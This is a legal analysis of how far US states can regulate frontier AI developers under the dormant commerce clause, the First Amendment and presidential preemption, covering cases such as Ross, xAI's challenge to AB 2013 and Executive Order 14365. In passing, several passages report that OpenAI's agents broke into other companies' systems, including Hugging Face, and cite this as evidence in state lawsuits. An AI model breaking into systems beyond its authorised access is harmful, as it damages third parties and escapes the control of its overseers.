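The pork producers lost at the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). All nine justices rejected an "almost per se" rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, said that *Healy* and similar cases were about states using price rules to protect their own businesses. He added that many ordinary state laws, such as those on libel and pollution, affect what people do in other states, and that the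 producers' rule would have put all of them in doubt.

The limit on a state's power to control conduct outside its borders survives in some form. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices refused to enforce an Illinois securities law because it directly regulated transactions outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Gorsuch distinguished the pork law from the Illinois law but did not overrule *MITE*.

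The justices split much more awkwardly on Pike balancing. The farmers needed five who thought both that judges could weigh this law's costs against its benefits and that the farmers had alleged a substantial burden:

| Justices | Could judges weigh this law's costs and benefits? | Did the farmers allege a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
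| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Six justices thought judges could weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the pork law's burden was substantial, but only four thought both, so the farmers lost. Those four would have sent the case back to a lower court, because the farmers had not yet had to prove anything. Perault and Ramaswamy are mistaken when they write that the four would have invalidated the law.

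This result is better for AI developers than it looks. In the pork case, Gorsuch and Barrett both thought farmers' costs couldn't be weighed against voters' moral objections. But an AI safety law is meant to prevent deaths and damage, which courts have weighed against business costs before, notably in trucking cases. If the same justices heard an AI case and Barrett thought the two sides could be compared, there might be five votes to weigh the costs and benefits of a rule with a heavy national burden, though the state could still win that weighing.

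Lower courts have a harder time deciding what to do. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion published by Andreessen Horowitz, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina says that four justices saw no burden where a company can comply by changing how it does business. Five disagreed, but under the Court's rules for reading divided decisions, the four justices' view may bind lower courts.

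### Minnesota's drug-price law

The limit on controlling outside conduct mattered in a 2025 case about generic drugs. Minnesota had banned manufacturers from excessively raising the price of generic drugs sold to consumers in the state, including by more than $30 for a 30-day supply. But manufacturers mostly sell to national wholesalers and don't control where the pills end up. Minnesota conceded that the state could penalise a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the pills later reached Minnesota.

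In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that Minnesota's drug price law probably violated the dormant commerce clause, and it upheld an order blocking the law while the case continued. The court said that a state can violate the clause without discriminating against interstate commerce if it controls the price of a sale that takes place wholly outside the state. In August the court refused to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). The case ended that November with a final judgment after the two sides reached an agreement.

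The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* calls the drug-pricing ruling one of the first major appeals rulings on out-of-state control since the pork case. The ruling gives developers limited help because the court was applying a rule about prices. A judge could accept the whole ruling and still think a safety rule is different.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has blocked one California law from applying to conduct in other states and upheld another that does. In 2015 it held that California couldn't require a resident who sold a painting in another state to pay the artist a 5% royalty. In 2025, after the pork case, it upheld a California law that bars owners of the state's card clubs from holding more than a small stake in casinos elsewhere. So a state can sometimes make a local licence depend on what the holder does elsewhere,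 but the art seller's residence in California wasn't enough to bring out-of-state sales under the state's law.

### Five rules for frontier developers

No court has applied these cases to a frontier law, so the outcomes below are estimates. The comparisons with pork show what each rule would control:

| State rule | The same rule for pigs | Main weakness in court | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
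| Publish a safety framework | Tell the public how you raise your pigs | It covers work done in other states | Should survive |
| Undergo an audit | Let an inspector check your farm | Every state might demand its own audit | Should survive |
| Do not release an unsafe model in this state | Do not sell pork from crated pigs here | A developer can't keep an open model out | Should survive for closed models |
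| Do not train such a model anywhere if you sell here | Do not crate any pig anywhere if you sell pork here | It controls conduct in other states | Most likely to fail |
| Do not train one inside this state | Do not crate pigs on farms here | It may push work out of the state | Should survive |

A court looking at a duty to publish a safety framework would first ask whether the state is regulating the company's business in the state or its work elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy object that such a duty makes a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about decisions its staff made outside the regulating state. But states often require such disclosures. A company that sells shares or franchises in a state may have to tell buyers there about its operations everywhere, and Gorsuch listed securities and franchise laws among the ordinary rules that the farmers' theory would have endangered.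 The burden is also small. Even the highest estimate of compliance work for RAISE is about $1.4 million, and a judge would have trouble calling that clearly excessive even if the paperwork seemed nearly useless.

The penalty for not publishing could be a bigger problem than the duty to publish. William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, is wary of bills that forbid a company to deploy a model anywhere until it has filed papers with one state, because the company then needs that state's permission to do business in the others. New York's amended RAISE Act mostly avoids this problem because it requires a disclosure statement only to develop or deploy a frontier model in New York.

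The pork case is a close comparison for an audit requirement. California planned to let private certifiers confirm that farms met Proposition 12, and most of those farms are in other states. If a state can ask for proof of how an Iowa farmer treats his pigs, it can probably ask for proof that a developer follows its own safety framework. A judge following *Healy* would then ask what would happen if all fifty states did the same. Fifty separate audits might be a real burden, but there would be very little extra work if every state accepted the same auditor's report. An audit law is therefore more likely to survive if it accepts equivalent audits from elsewhere.

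A state's ban on releasing unsafe models within its borders closely resembles Proposition 12. The Court has said since 1880 that a state may keep out goods it fairly judges harmful to its citizens, as long as it doesn't discriminate. Most leading developers run their models on their own servers, so they could block access from New York and serve everyone else. They couldn't do this with an open model, which anyone can download and run. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a developer who released an open model in Washington State could be liable in New York for what someone else did with it there, even if the licence banned use in New York. This is their best example, but a legislature could address it by covering only developers that themselves offer the model to people in the state.

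However, a release ban in one state would do little against catastrophic risks, so its local benefit is modest. If a terrorist in Nevada used a model to make a virus, Californians could die of it even if nobody in California had access to the model. To protect its residents properly, California would have to stop anyone from training or releasing the dangerous model anywhere, which is the kind of control the second test is meant to prevent.

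### Why a ban on training elsewhere is most exposed

Legislators could write a rule about out-of-state training in two ways. The first is to ban the sale in their state of any model trained without certain safeguards. Proposition 12 takes this form, because it regulates a local sale according to how the product was made. The developer could still train models it doesn't sell there however it liked, just as an Iowa farmer can crate the pigs he sells in Ohio.

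States could also forbid any company that does business there to train a dangerous model, whether or not it sells that model in the state. This is much harder to defend. Mezzina thinks even a California law against raising pigs inhumanely, if the pork later reaches California, would raise serious constitutional questions, because the state would be regulating the farm directly. A ban on all dangerous training goes further, since it also covers models that never reach the state. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer on the panel, says a state would be vulnerable if its only connection to conduct outside the state was that the company had registered or hired staff there.

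Unfortunately for anyone who wants to slow development, only the broader version covers a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

Even if a court did not strike down a ban on training elsewhere for controlling conduct outside the state, it would still weigh the ban's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Suppose the ban cost developers $500 million a year and lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed 10,000 of the state's residents by 0.1 percentage points. It would save an average of ten lives a year, worth about $130 million at the roughly $13 million per life that federal transport officials use, and a judge might well call the burden excessive. If the ban lowered the chance by one percentage point instead, the benefit would be $1.3 billion and the law would easily pass. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so a judge would have to decide how uncertain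 an estimate the state may rely on.

Jay thinks the developer could also rely on the Due Process Clause, which stops a state from punishing people for conduct that has no real connection to that state. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause* notes that Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed several more clauses that might limit a law like Proposition 12, including the one requiring states to respect each other's laws and judgments.

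### Banning training inside the state

A ban on training dangerous models within the state's own borders would be much easier to defend in court. Florida's constitution already forbids Florida farmers to confine pregnant pigs so tightly that they can't turn around, and a ban on training in Florida would be the same kind of law. A developer could object that training elsewhere costs more, but it could still sell the model nationwide, so the burden on interstate commerce would be hard to call excessive.

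A state ban on the physical training of frontier models is also easy to avoid. None of the six large data-centre sites that Epoch AI lists is in New York or California, so a ban in either state would not affect any of them.

California could make such a rule much more effective by defining training to include the work of the people who design, start and supervise the run. Many of them work in San Francisco even when the chips are in Texas, so California would be regulating something that happens partly within the state. OpenAI or Anthropic could avoid the rule only by moving staff, which is slower and more disruptive than renting chips elsewhere. A judge would probably still ask whether California was using a few engineers as a pretext for controlling a data centre in another state. But this version is far more likely to survive a legal challenge than an order to every company that sells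 a chatbot in California, and it could slow development.

California also has an advantage over New York and Illinois in court. Judges have deferred more to state safety laws when the cost falls mainly on local businesses, because those businesses can complain to their own legislators. AI companies in San Francisco employ many California voters and pay a lot of state tax, so they have more influence in Sacramento than pork farmers in Iowa, who can't vote there.

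### Is a frontier model one product?

Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, doesn't think the pork case helps the states much. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he argues that "a pig is a pig," but a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from one trained to meet another's. Since developers can't afford to train a separate model for each state, he would let states regulate how people use AI locally and leave regulation of frontier model development to the federal government.

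Frazier is right that training is hard to divide by state. A farmer can send uncrated pigs to California and the others to Ohio, but a developer normally has one base model for everyone. A state rule on training therefore affects the rest of the country more than Proposition 12 did. That alone doesn't make the rule unconstitutional, because *Ross* rejected the idea that effects outside the state are enough to strike down a law. Frazier's argument also doesn't apply to a law that only requires the developer to publish a document about the model.

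In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier acknowledges that scholars and courts disagree about which part of the Constitution limits a state's power outside its borders. He later proposed an answer. Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, argues that courts have long applied a rule they never named, under which a state law is invalid if it does any of three things:

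- closes off access to a national market;
- divides up a subject that needs one national rule;
- hinders a sustained federal initiative.

He takes the three parts from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland, and Washington State refused him a permit because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Court ruled for Buck. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the state was preventing competition rather than making roads safer, that the adequacy of interstate competition was for the federal government to judge, and that the refusal defeated the purpose of federal spending on highways.

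Of the cases Frazier cites, *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945) is probably the most useful for AI. Arizona limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, while freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125. Railways had to break up long trains on one side of the state and reassemble them on the other. The Court struck down the limit because it thought any such rule had to be national, even though Congress had declined to regulate train length. Frazier says rules on who may develop frontier models, and when, must also be national. If he is right, Congress's failure to act wouldn't help a state defend such rules.

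But the Supreme Court said in *Ross* that it has only rarely found a whole subject closed to the states under the commerce clause, and then only when differing rules would impede the flow of goods between states. It distinguished pork from those cases, saying that "pigs are not trucks or trains." Differing disclosure laws for frontier models don't impede trade in that way either, since they don't stop anyone in Ohio from using ChatGPT, though a rule that delayed a model nationwide would look more like Arizona's limit on train length.

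In the train and truck cases, the courts also didn't believe that the state laws improved safety. Iowa banned 65-foot trucks that neighbouring states allowed, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1981 after finding that these trucks were no more dangerous than the shorter ones Iowa permitted. A state banning dangerous training would have much better evidence of danger than Iowa did, because AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

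Frazier acknowledges that he is combining older decisions and that only a few of them support each part of his doctrine. A trial judge is unlikely to strike down a law on a theory that no higher court has adopted. His main example is also weak. He writes that a developer can't train models that satisfy both New York and California, but neither state's law requires a particular way of training a model. The doctrine fits a state law that bans training in other states far better than it fits RAISE.

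If courts did adopt it, they might also restrict states' control over electricity and land. Frazier argues that when the country needs data centres for its security, hundreds of counties can't be free to ban them. Under the ordinary tests, a county that refuses to host a data centre looks much safer from legal challenge.

### Can developers tailor a model to each state?

The *Harvard Law Review* essay sides with the states. It argues that the technical problem in *Pataki* has mostly gone away, because websites can now detect a visitor's location and turn features on or off accordingly. AI companies already adjust their products to different countries' laws. So a state rule no longer forces a company to change its service everywhere, and a court should want evidence that complying is infeasible before striking the rule down.

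Rules on a model's release are easy to limit to users in one state. Mezzina describes a case in which CNN challenged a California law requiring captions on online videos, and California answered that CNN could limit the captions to viewers in California. A developer could likewise delay a model, disable a feature or add a filter only for users in one state.

A company can't use location checks to confine a state's training rules to users in that state, because it has already trained the model by the time it checks. It can adapt a finished model for different states with further training, but a rule on how much computing power to use, or on whether to train at all, has to apply to the original run. The essay says that existing state AI laws don't "mandate uniform nationwide design choices as a condition of market access". This is a fair description of the disclosure laws, but a ban on training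 anywhere would impose such a choice, so the essay's defence of today's laws does little to support such a ban.

A state defending a training rule would do better to argue from *Ross* that companies have no right to sell in every state on their preferred terms. Four justices thought it enough that farmers could change their methods or stay out of California. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI companies often can't leave a state, because open models spread everywhere, and can't pass on their costs, because many of their products are free. The second point is weak for the large developers that face the heaviest duties under the frontier laws, since they could raise prices for their many paying customers.

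The essay's most recent authority is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. In the essay's reading, the Court recognised that the internet has changed since the 1990s. But *Paxton*, as the essay acknowledges, is a First Amendment case. It concerned adults' right to see lawful material, and the Court wasn't asked how much Texas could burden interstate commerce. Using it to defend state AI laws against a commerce clause challenge is the essay's own inference. That inference is reasonable for a rule about which users can open a website, but it has little bearing on model training.

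### Which case will come first?

No court is known to have decided whether a state frontier law violates the dormant commerce clause. In late 2025, Farlow reported that nobody had asked a court to rule on the state AI laws he discussed. xAI has since sued Colorado, but over a law that mainly concerns discrimination by AI systems. The large developers have little reason to challenge SB 53. Several welcomed it, and a complaint about a few hundred hours of paperwork would be the weakest case a company could start with.

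A developer would have a much better constitutional argument against an order to stop training. Florida has asked its own courts to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without outside approval, wherever OpenAI does the work. That is close to a state law banning companies that sell there from training models anywhere, except that it would come from a judge and apply to one company. OpenAI could cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996), in which an Alabama jury had awarded millions of dollars in punitive damages against BMW for selling repainted cars as new. The Supreme Court held that Alabama couldn't penalise the company in order to change conduct that was lawful in other states. Florida would have to show that it was protecting Floridians from a danger that would reach them, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents would be its best evidence.

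## Do free speech rights limit what states can demand of developers?

A state law that survives a commerce clause challenge may still violate the First Amendment, which binds the states as well as Congress. The amendment protects the right to stay silent along with the right to speak. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that West Virginia couldn't make schoolchildren salute the flag, and companies now use the same principle, which lawyers call the compelled speech doctrine, to resist government demands that they publish information. The state frontier laws rely heavily on publication, so developers have an obvious ground to challenge them.

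Developers can also object to rules about what a model may say, such as a ban on chatbots criticising vaccines, but the frontier laws contain no such rules. A more ambitious objection is that training a model is itself a form of speech, which would give developers a defence against a ban on training.

### How closely does a court look?

The result often depends on which level of review the judge applies:

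| Level of review | When it applies | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | The duty reasonably serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
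| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial, and most rules triggered by what someone says | The interest is compelling, and nothing less restrictive would achieve it |

*Zauderer* (1985) involved an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. States usually win under the *Zauderer* standard, but they usually lose under strict scrutiny.

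Commercial speech, in its narrowest sense, is speech that proposes a sale. A safety framework on a company's website doesn't propose one, so a developer can argue for strict scrutiny. But the Ninth Circuit defines commercial speech more broadly.

### Rulings on social media

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms remove or demote posts. The Court said that a platform engages in expression when it chooses what to show under its own standards, much like a newspaper editor. It didn't decide whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had looked mainly at news feeds and ignored services such as direct messages. To get a whole law struck down, a company has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A developer with one good objection to SB 53 would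 therefore struggle to get the whole law struck down.

*Moody* helps developers more against rules on what a model says. A company that trains its model to refuse some requests and answer others in a certain way is making choices a bit like an editor's. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that every automated choice would count as protected expression, for instance if a platform let an AI tool decide for itself which posts were hateful.

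Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are closer to the frontier laws because they concern required reports. *X Corp. v. Bonta* dealt with a California law that made large social media companies report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably failed strict scrutiny, because a company that explains what it counts as hate speech is giving an opinion on a political controversy. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

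*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a state law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. Although the state kept these assessments confidential, the court treated them as compelled speech. It held that the duty was probably unconstitutional because it made companies judge which speech was bad for children, but added that a duty to assess other kinds of risk might be constitutional. A duty to assess whether a model could attack a power grid wouldn't require companies to judge speech.

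### Drug prices and greenhouse gases

The Ninth Circuit has since become more willing to uphold disclosure laws. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report large price rises, along with their costs, profits and the factors behind each rise. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Koh classed these reports as commercial speech because they give economic information about particular drugs on the market, and held that the law survives intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech.

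On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel found that California can probably require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but probably can't require them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or assess publicly the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The court allowed the first requirement because it covers "factual information on emissions generated through the reporting entities' own operations" that matters to investors, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The risk assessments failed because they called for predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

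This is a preliminary ruling, and WilmerHale expects further review. A frontier developer's safety framework contains both kinds of material.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to develop any generative AI system available to Californians. The summary covers twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers don't have to publish the datasets or the finished model.

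xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might check whether a model had trained on medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not that it was likely to win. He also rejected xAI's claim that the law was too vague.

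xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on November 18. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes.

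*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The comparison seems about right for a general summary, though a food company doesn't usually have to name its suppliers.

### Would publication take a company's property?

xAI also argues that California is taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that a government which publishes secrets it had promised to keep may owe compensation. Where it made no such promise, the owner has a much weaker claim. Judges look at the economic damage, the kind of government action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested.

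Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't explained what was special about its own. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which weakened xAI's case.

xAI could still come back with better evidence. AB 2013 applies to some models that companies released before the law existed, so those developers couldn't have planned for it. Oregon's drug manufacturers lost a similar claim partly because the state's trade-secret law had long allowed disclosure in the public interest. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, also reads that ruling as denying protection to companies in heavily regulated industries. When xAI collected its earlier data, hardly anyone regulated AI.

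PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review both parts of the Oregon decision, including whether correcting "information asymmetries" about a product is enough to justify a reporting duty (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). xAI also filed a brief in the case. In June the Court asked for the federal government's views (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026). If the Court took the case and ruled for PhRMA, California would lose its best precedent for AB 2013 and probably for SB 53.

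The takings argument is weaker against SB 53 itself, because that law lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

Most of the requirement to publish a **safety framework** should survive a First Amendment challenge. The developer has to describe its own tests, security and decision-making, which is closer to reporting its own emissions than to predicting climate policy. SB 53 also supplies the definition of catastrophic risk, so the company doesn't have to take a position on which harms matter.

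The state's case is weak on forecasting, because a framework has to explain how the company will judge dangers that may never have occurred, and whether AI could cause a catastrophe is politically contested. A developer could argue, as the business groups did about climate risk, that the state should encourage voluntary publication instead of requiring it. California could answer that voluntary publication was unreliable, since Google and xAI both released models in 2025 weeks before they published the safety documents. The summaries of risk from internal use seem more open to challenge because they describe models that nobody can buy, so the state would have to argue that investors care about those risks too.

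A **confidential incident report** looks safer. It describes something that has already happened in the company's own systems, and confidentiality protects trade secrets. But confidentiality also makes the report harder to defend as commercial speech, because a report that customers never see can't help them choose a product. *NetChoice v. Bonta* shows that confidentiality alone isn't enough for a reporting duty to survive a First Amendment challenge. However, employers already have to report workplace deaths to safety regulators, and a judge would be reluctant to issue a ruling that endangered rules like that.

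An **independent audit** requirement mostly regulates conduct, since the company has to open its systems and answer an auditor's questions. Making the company publish the auditor's criticisms could raise a speech problem. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that California couldn't make a utility put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A compliance audit like Illinois's is much more factual than that newsletter. An audit of whether a model's answers were fair or harmful would be easier to challenge on free speech grounds.

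### Is training a model speech?

Developers can make a serious argument that the First Amendment protects training a model. A model's answers are words that people read for facts and ideas, and the First Amendment protects some of the steps needed to produce speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. A ban on training would go further than that tax, because it would prevent the words from existing. Developers also choose a model's values and manner, which resembles the editing that *Moody* protects. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be speech.

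The state would reply that training is an industrial process that produces a machine, and that the machine can do many things that aren't speech, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The state's best precedent may be *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York used a public health nuisance law to close an adult bookshop where prostitution was taking place. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. California and Florida are suing OpenAI under nuisance law too.

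Courts have said little about AI specifically. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

The conduct argument seems stronger for a model that acts on its own, but the wording of the ban matters a lot. A state can't win just by calling its law a regulation of conduct. California defended a law this way that protects workers who skip meetings about their employer's political or religious views. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because the law applied only when the employer gave an opinion on those subjects.

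A state ban on training models that can hack into a bank without human help would target what the model does. If the state instead banned models that can produce instructions for making nerve gas, the ban would depend on the content of the model's output, and a judge might well apply strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether a milder measure, such as better filters, would work.

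A limit on computing power avoids this difficulty because it applies regardless of what the model outputs. A judge might not have to decide whether training is speech. When the Supreme Court upheld the federal law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, it assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. A state defending a compute limit could ask a court to take the same approach, but it would have to explain why it was stopping harmless large models along with dangerous ones.

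Florida wants an order that would require OpenAI to get outside approval for new models. If a model is speech, such an order would be a prior restraint because it requires approval in advance, and courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards. They have occasionally allowed them, as in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work.

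### Do speech rights favour weaker laws?

Free speech rights limit these demands to some extent. Duties to disclose plain facts, such as what went wrong, which tests the company ran and what data it used, are the easiest to defend. A developer can write most of that down while training continues. A duty to judge how dangerous a model is and explain that judgment publicly is easier to challenge in court. It could also cause more delay, because a company that has called its own model dangerous will find it hard to release that model.

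A speech challenge can also stop a law before it has any effect. Judges usually treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm, which makes an early injunction easier to get. The first reports under California's climate-risk law were due on January 1, 2026, but the Ninth Circuit paused the law in November 2025, and companies still don't have to comply.

But the climate ruling gives states a reason to regulate more directly. According to Morrison Foerster, the court said that California could have cut emissions by regulating them, which would restrict speech less than making companies write about climate risk. A state could apply that reasoning to AI by requiring developers to keep autonomous agents in isolated test systems, or by barring the release of models that fail a specified security test. These rules would not require developers to publish opinions, and either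 one could delay a model much longer than a safety framework does.

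## Can the President set state AI laws aside without Congress?

Free speech and commerce clause challenges take years, and each one addresses a single law. Trump wanted a quicker way to override state AI laws, but Congress twice declined to provide one in 2025. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he objects that state AI laws form a patchwork, push ideological bias into models and reach beyond state borders, and he directs four federal agencies to act against the most "onerous" of them.

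The order did not cancel any state law, though some early reports suggested that it had. In Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), Mike Masnick criticised major outlets for announcing that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws.

### Why an order can't displace a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. An executive order is an instruction from the President to the people who work for him. It can override state law only if he is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him.

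*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how strict this limit is. The International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, because Congress had never made the treaty obligation binding on state courts and the President couldn't do so alone.

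A possible exception is a state law that interferes with the President's agreements with foreign governments. In 2003 the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with agreements that President Bill Clinton had reached with Germany and other countries. If Trump signed an agreement with another government about reporting on AI models, his lawyers could make a similar argument against SB 53. The argument would be weak, because the Court in *Medellín* treated the earlier cases as being about settling claims with foreign governments, which presidents have done for two centuries. The 2025 order mentions a race with "adversaries", but that would not support the argument because it is not an agreement with another government.

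Federal agencies can override state law only with power Congress has delegated to them. The Transportation Department could override an injured driver's claim about airbags because Congress had told it to set car safety standards and it had issued a formal rule. To override a state law on frontier models, an agency would need a statute giving it authority over AI developers, a binding rule made under that statute, and a real conflict between that rule and the state law.

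### The order's five tools

| Tool | Legal authority the order cites | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | No specific statute | January 10, 2026 | Began on January 9; part of a broader task force since October |
| Commerce Department list of onerous state laws | A statute on telecommunications and information policy | March 11, 2026 | No known list |
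| Limits on broadband money | The statute behind the grant programme | March 11, 2026 | No known notice |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | None | 90 days after the Commerce list | No sign that it has begun |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | The federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, not final |

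Only the Justice Department met its deadline, as Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote in June for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Commerce had not yet published its list or its notice about broadband money. Both were probably still unpublished on November 29, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the main attempts to override state laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement.

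The missing list matters because the funding condition and the FCC proceeding both depend on it. Commerce must list any law that makes a model alter its "truthful outputs", and any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 would be an obvious candidate for the second group. A leaked draft of the order cited California's disclosure rules as an example of bad state regulation, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, but the signed version named only Colorado's law.

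The list would not invalidate any state law, since it is only the department's opinion. The delay may have helped the administration a little, because a legislator who doesn't know which laws the department will consider onerous may avoid all of them.

### Can the administration withhold broadband money?

Congress created the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The Trump administration told states to choose cheaper projects, which left roughly $20 billion unspent. The order would make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

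Congress can attach conditions to its grants. In 1987 the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The condition has to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and the threat can't be so large that a state has no real choice. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had made the threat too large when it threatened states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which was over a tenth of an average state's budget.

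The President can't impose a grant condition that Congress didn't authorise. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Trump for this reason when he tried to withhold grants from San Francisco and Santa Clara County over their immigration policies. Commerce would therefore have to find its authority in the BEAD statute, which is about building networks. The order requires the department to explain how fragmented AI laws "undermine BEAD-funded deployments", presumably to connect those laws to the statute's purpose. The connection is weak, because an AI company's safety framework has no obvious effect on whether a rural home gets fibre broadband.

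The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a freeze on state AI laws makes the argument even harder to defend. The version that senators removed used BEAD money as leverage, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Judges usually give little weight to a failed proposal, but it is awkward for Commerce to claim a power that the Senate had just refused to create.

Even a lawful condition might not persuade the states that matter most. California's whole BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, roughly 0.6% of a year's state spending, and only part of it is left over. West Virginia's was about $1.2 billion, and its general fund is only around $5 billion a year. So the threat is strongest against poor rural states, which are among the least likely to host or regulate a frontier developer.

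The order also tells every federal agency to review its discretionary grants. An agency could ask a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while receiving the money. That would avoid the preemption problem, because the state would be suspending its own law, but the agency would still need permission from Congress to require the agreement.

### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC proceeding targets the frontier laws most directly. The order asks the commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws, and SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 mostly require reporting and disclosure.

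It also has the weakest legal basis. Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio, which doesn't include training a model. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the commission couldn't impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after giving up its own authority to impose such rules. The commission would have even more trouble overriding state rules for AI developers, which it has never regulated.

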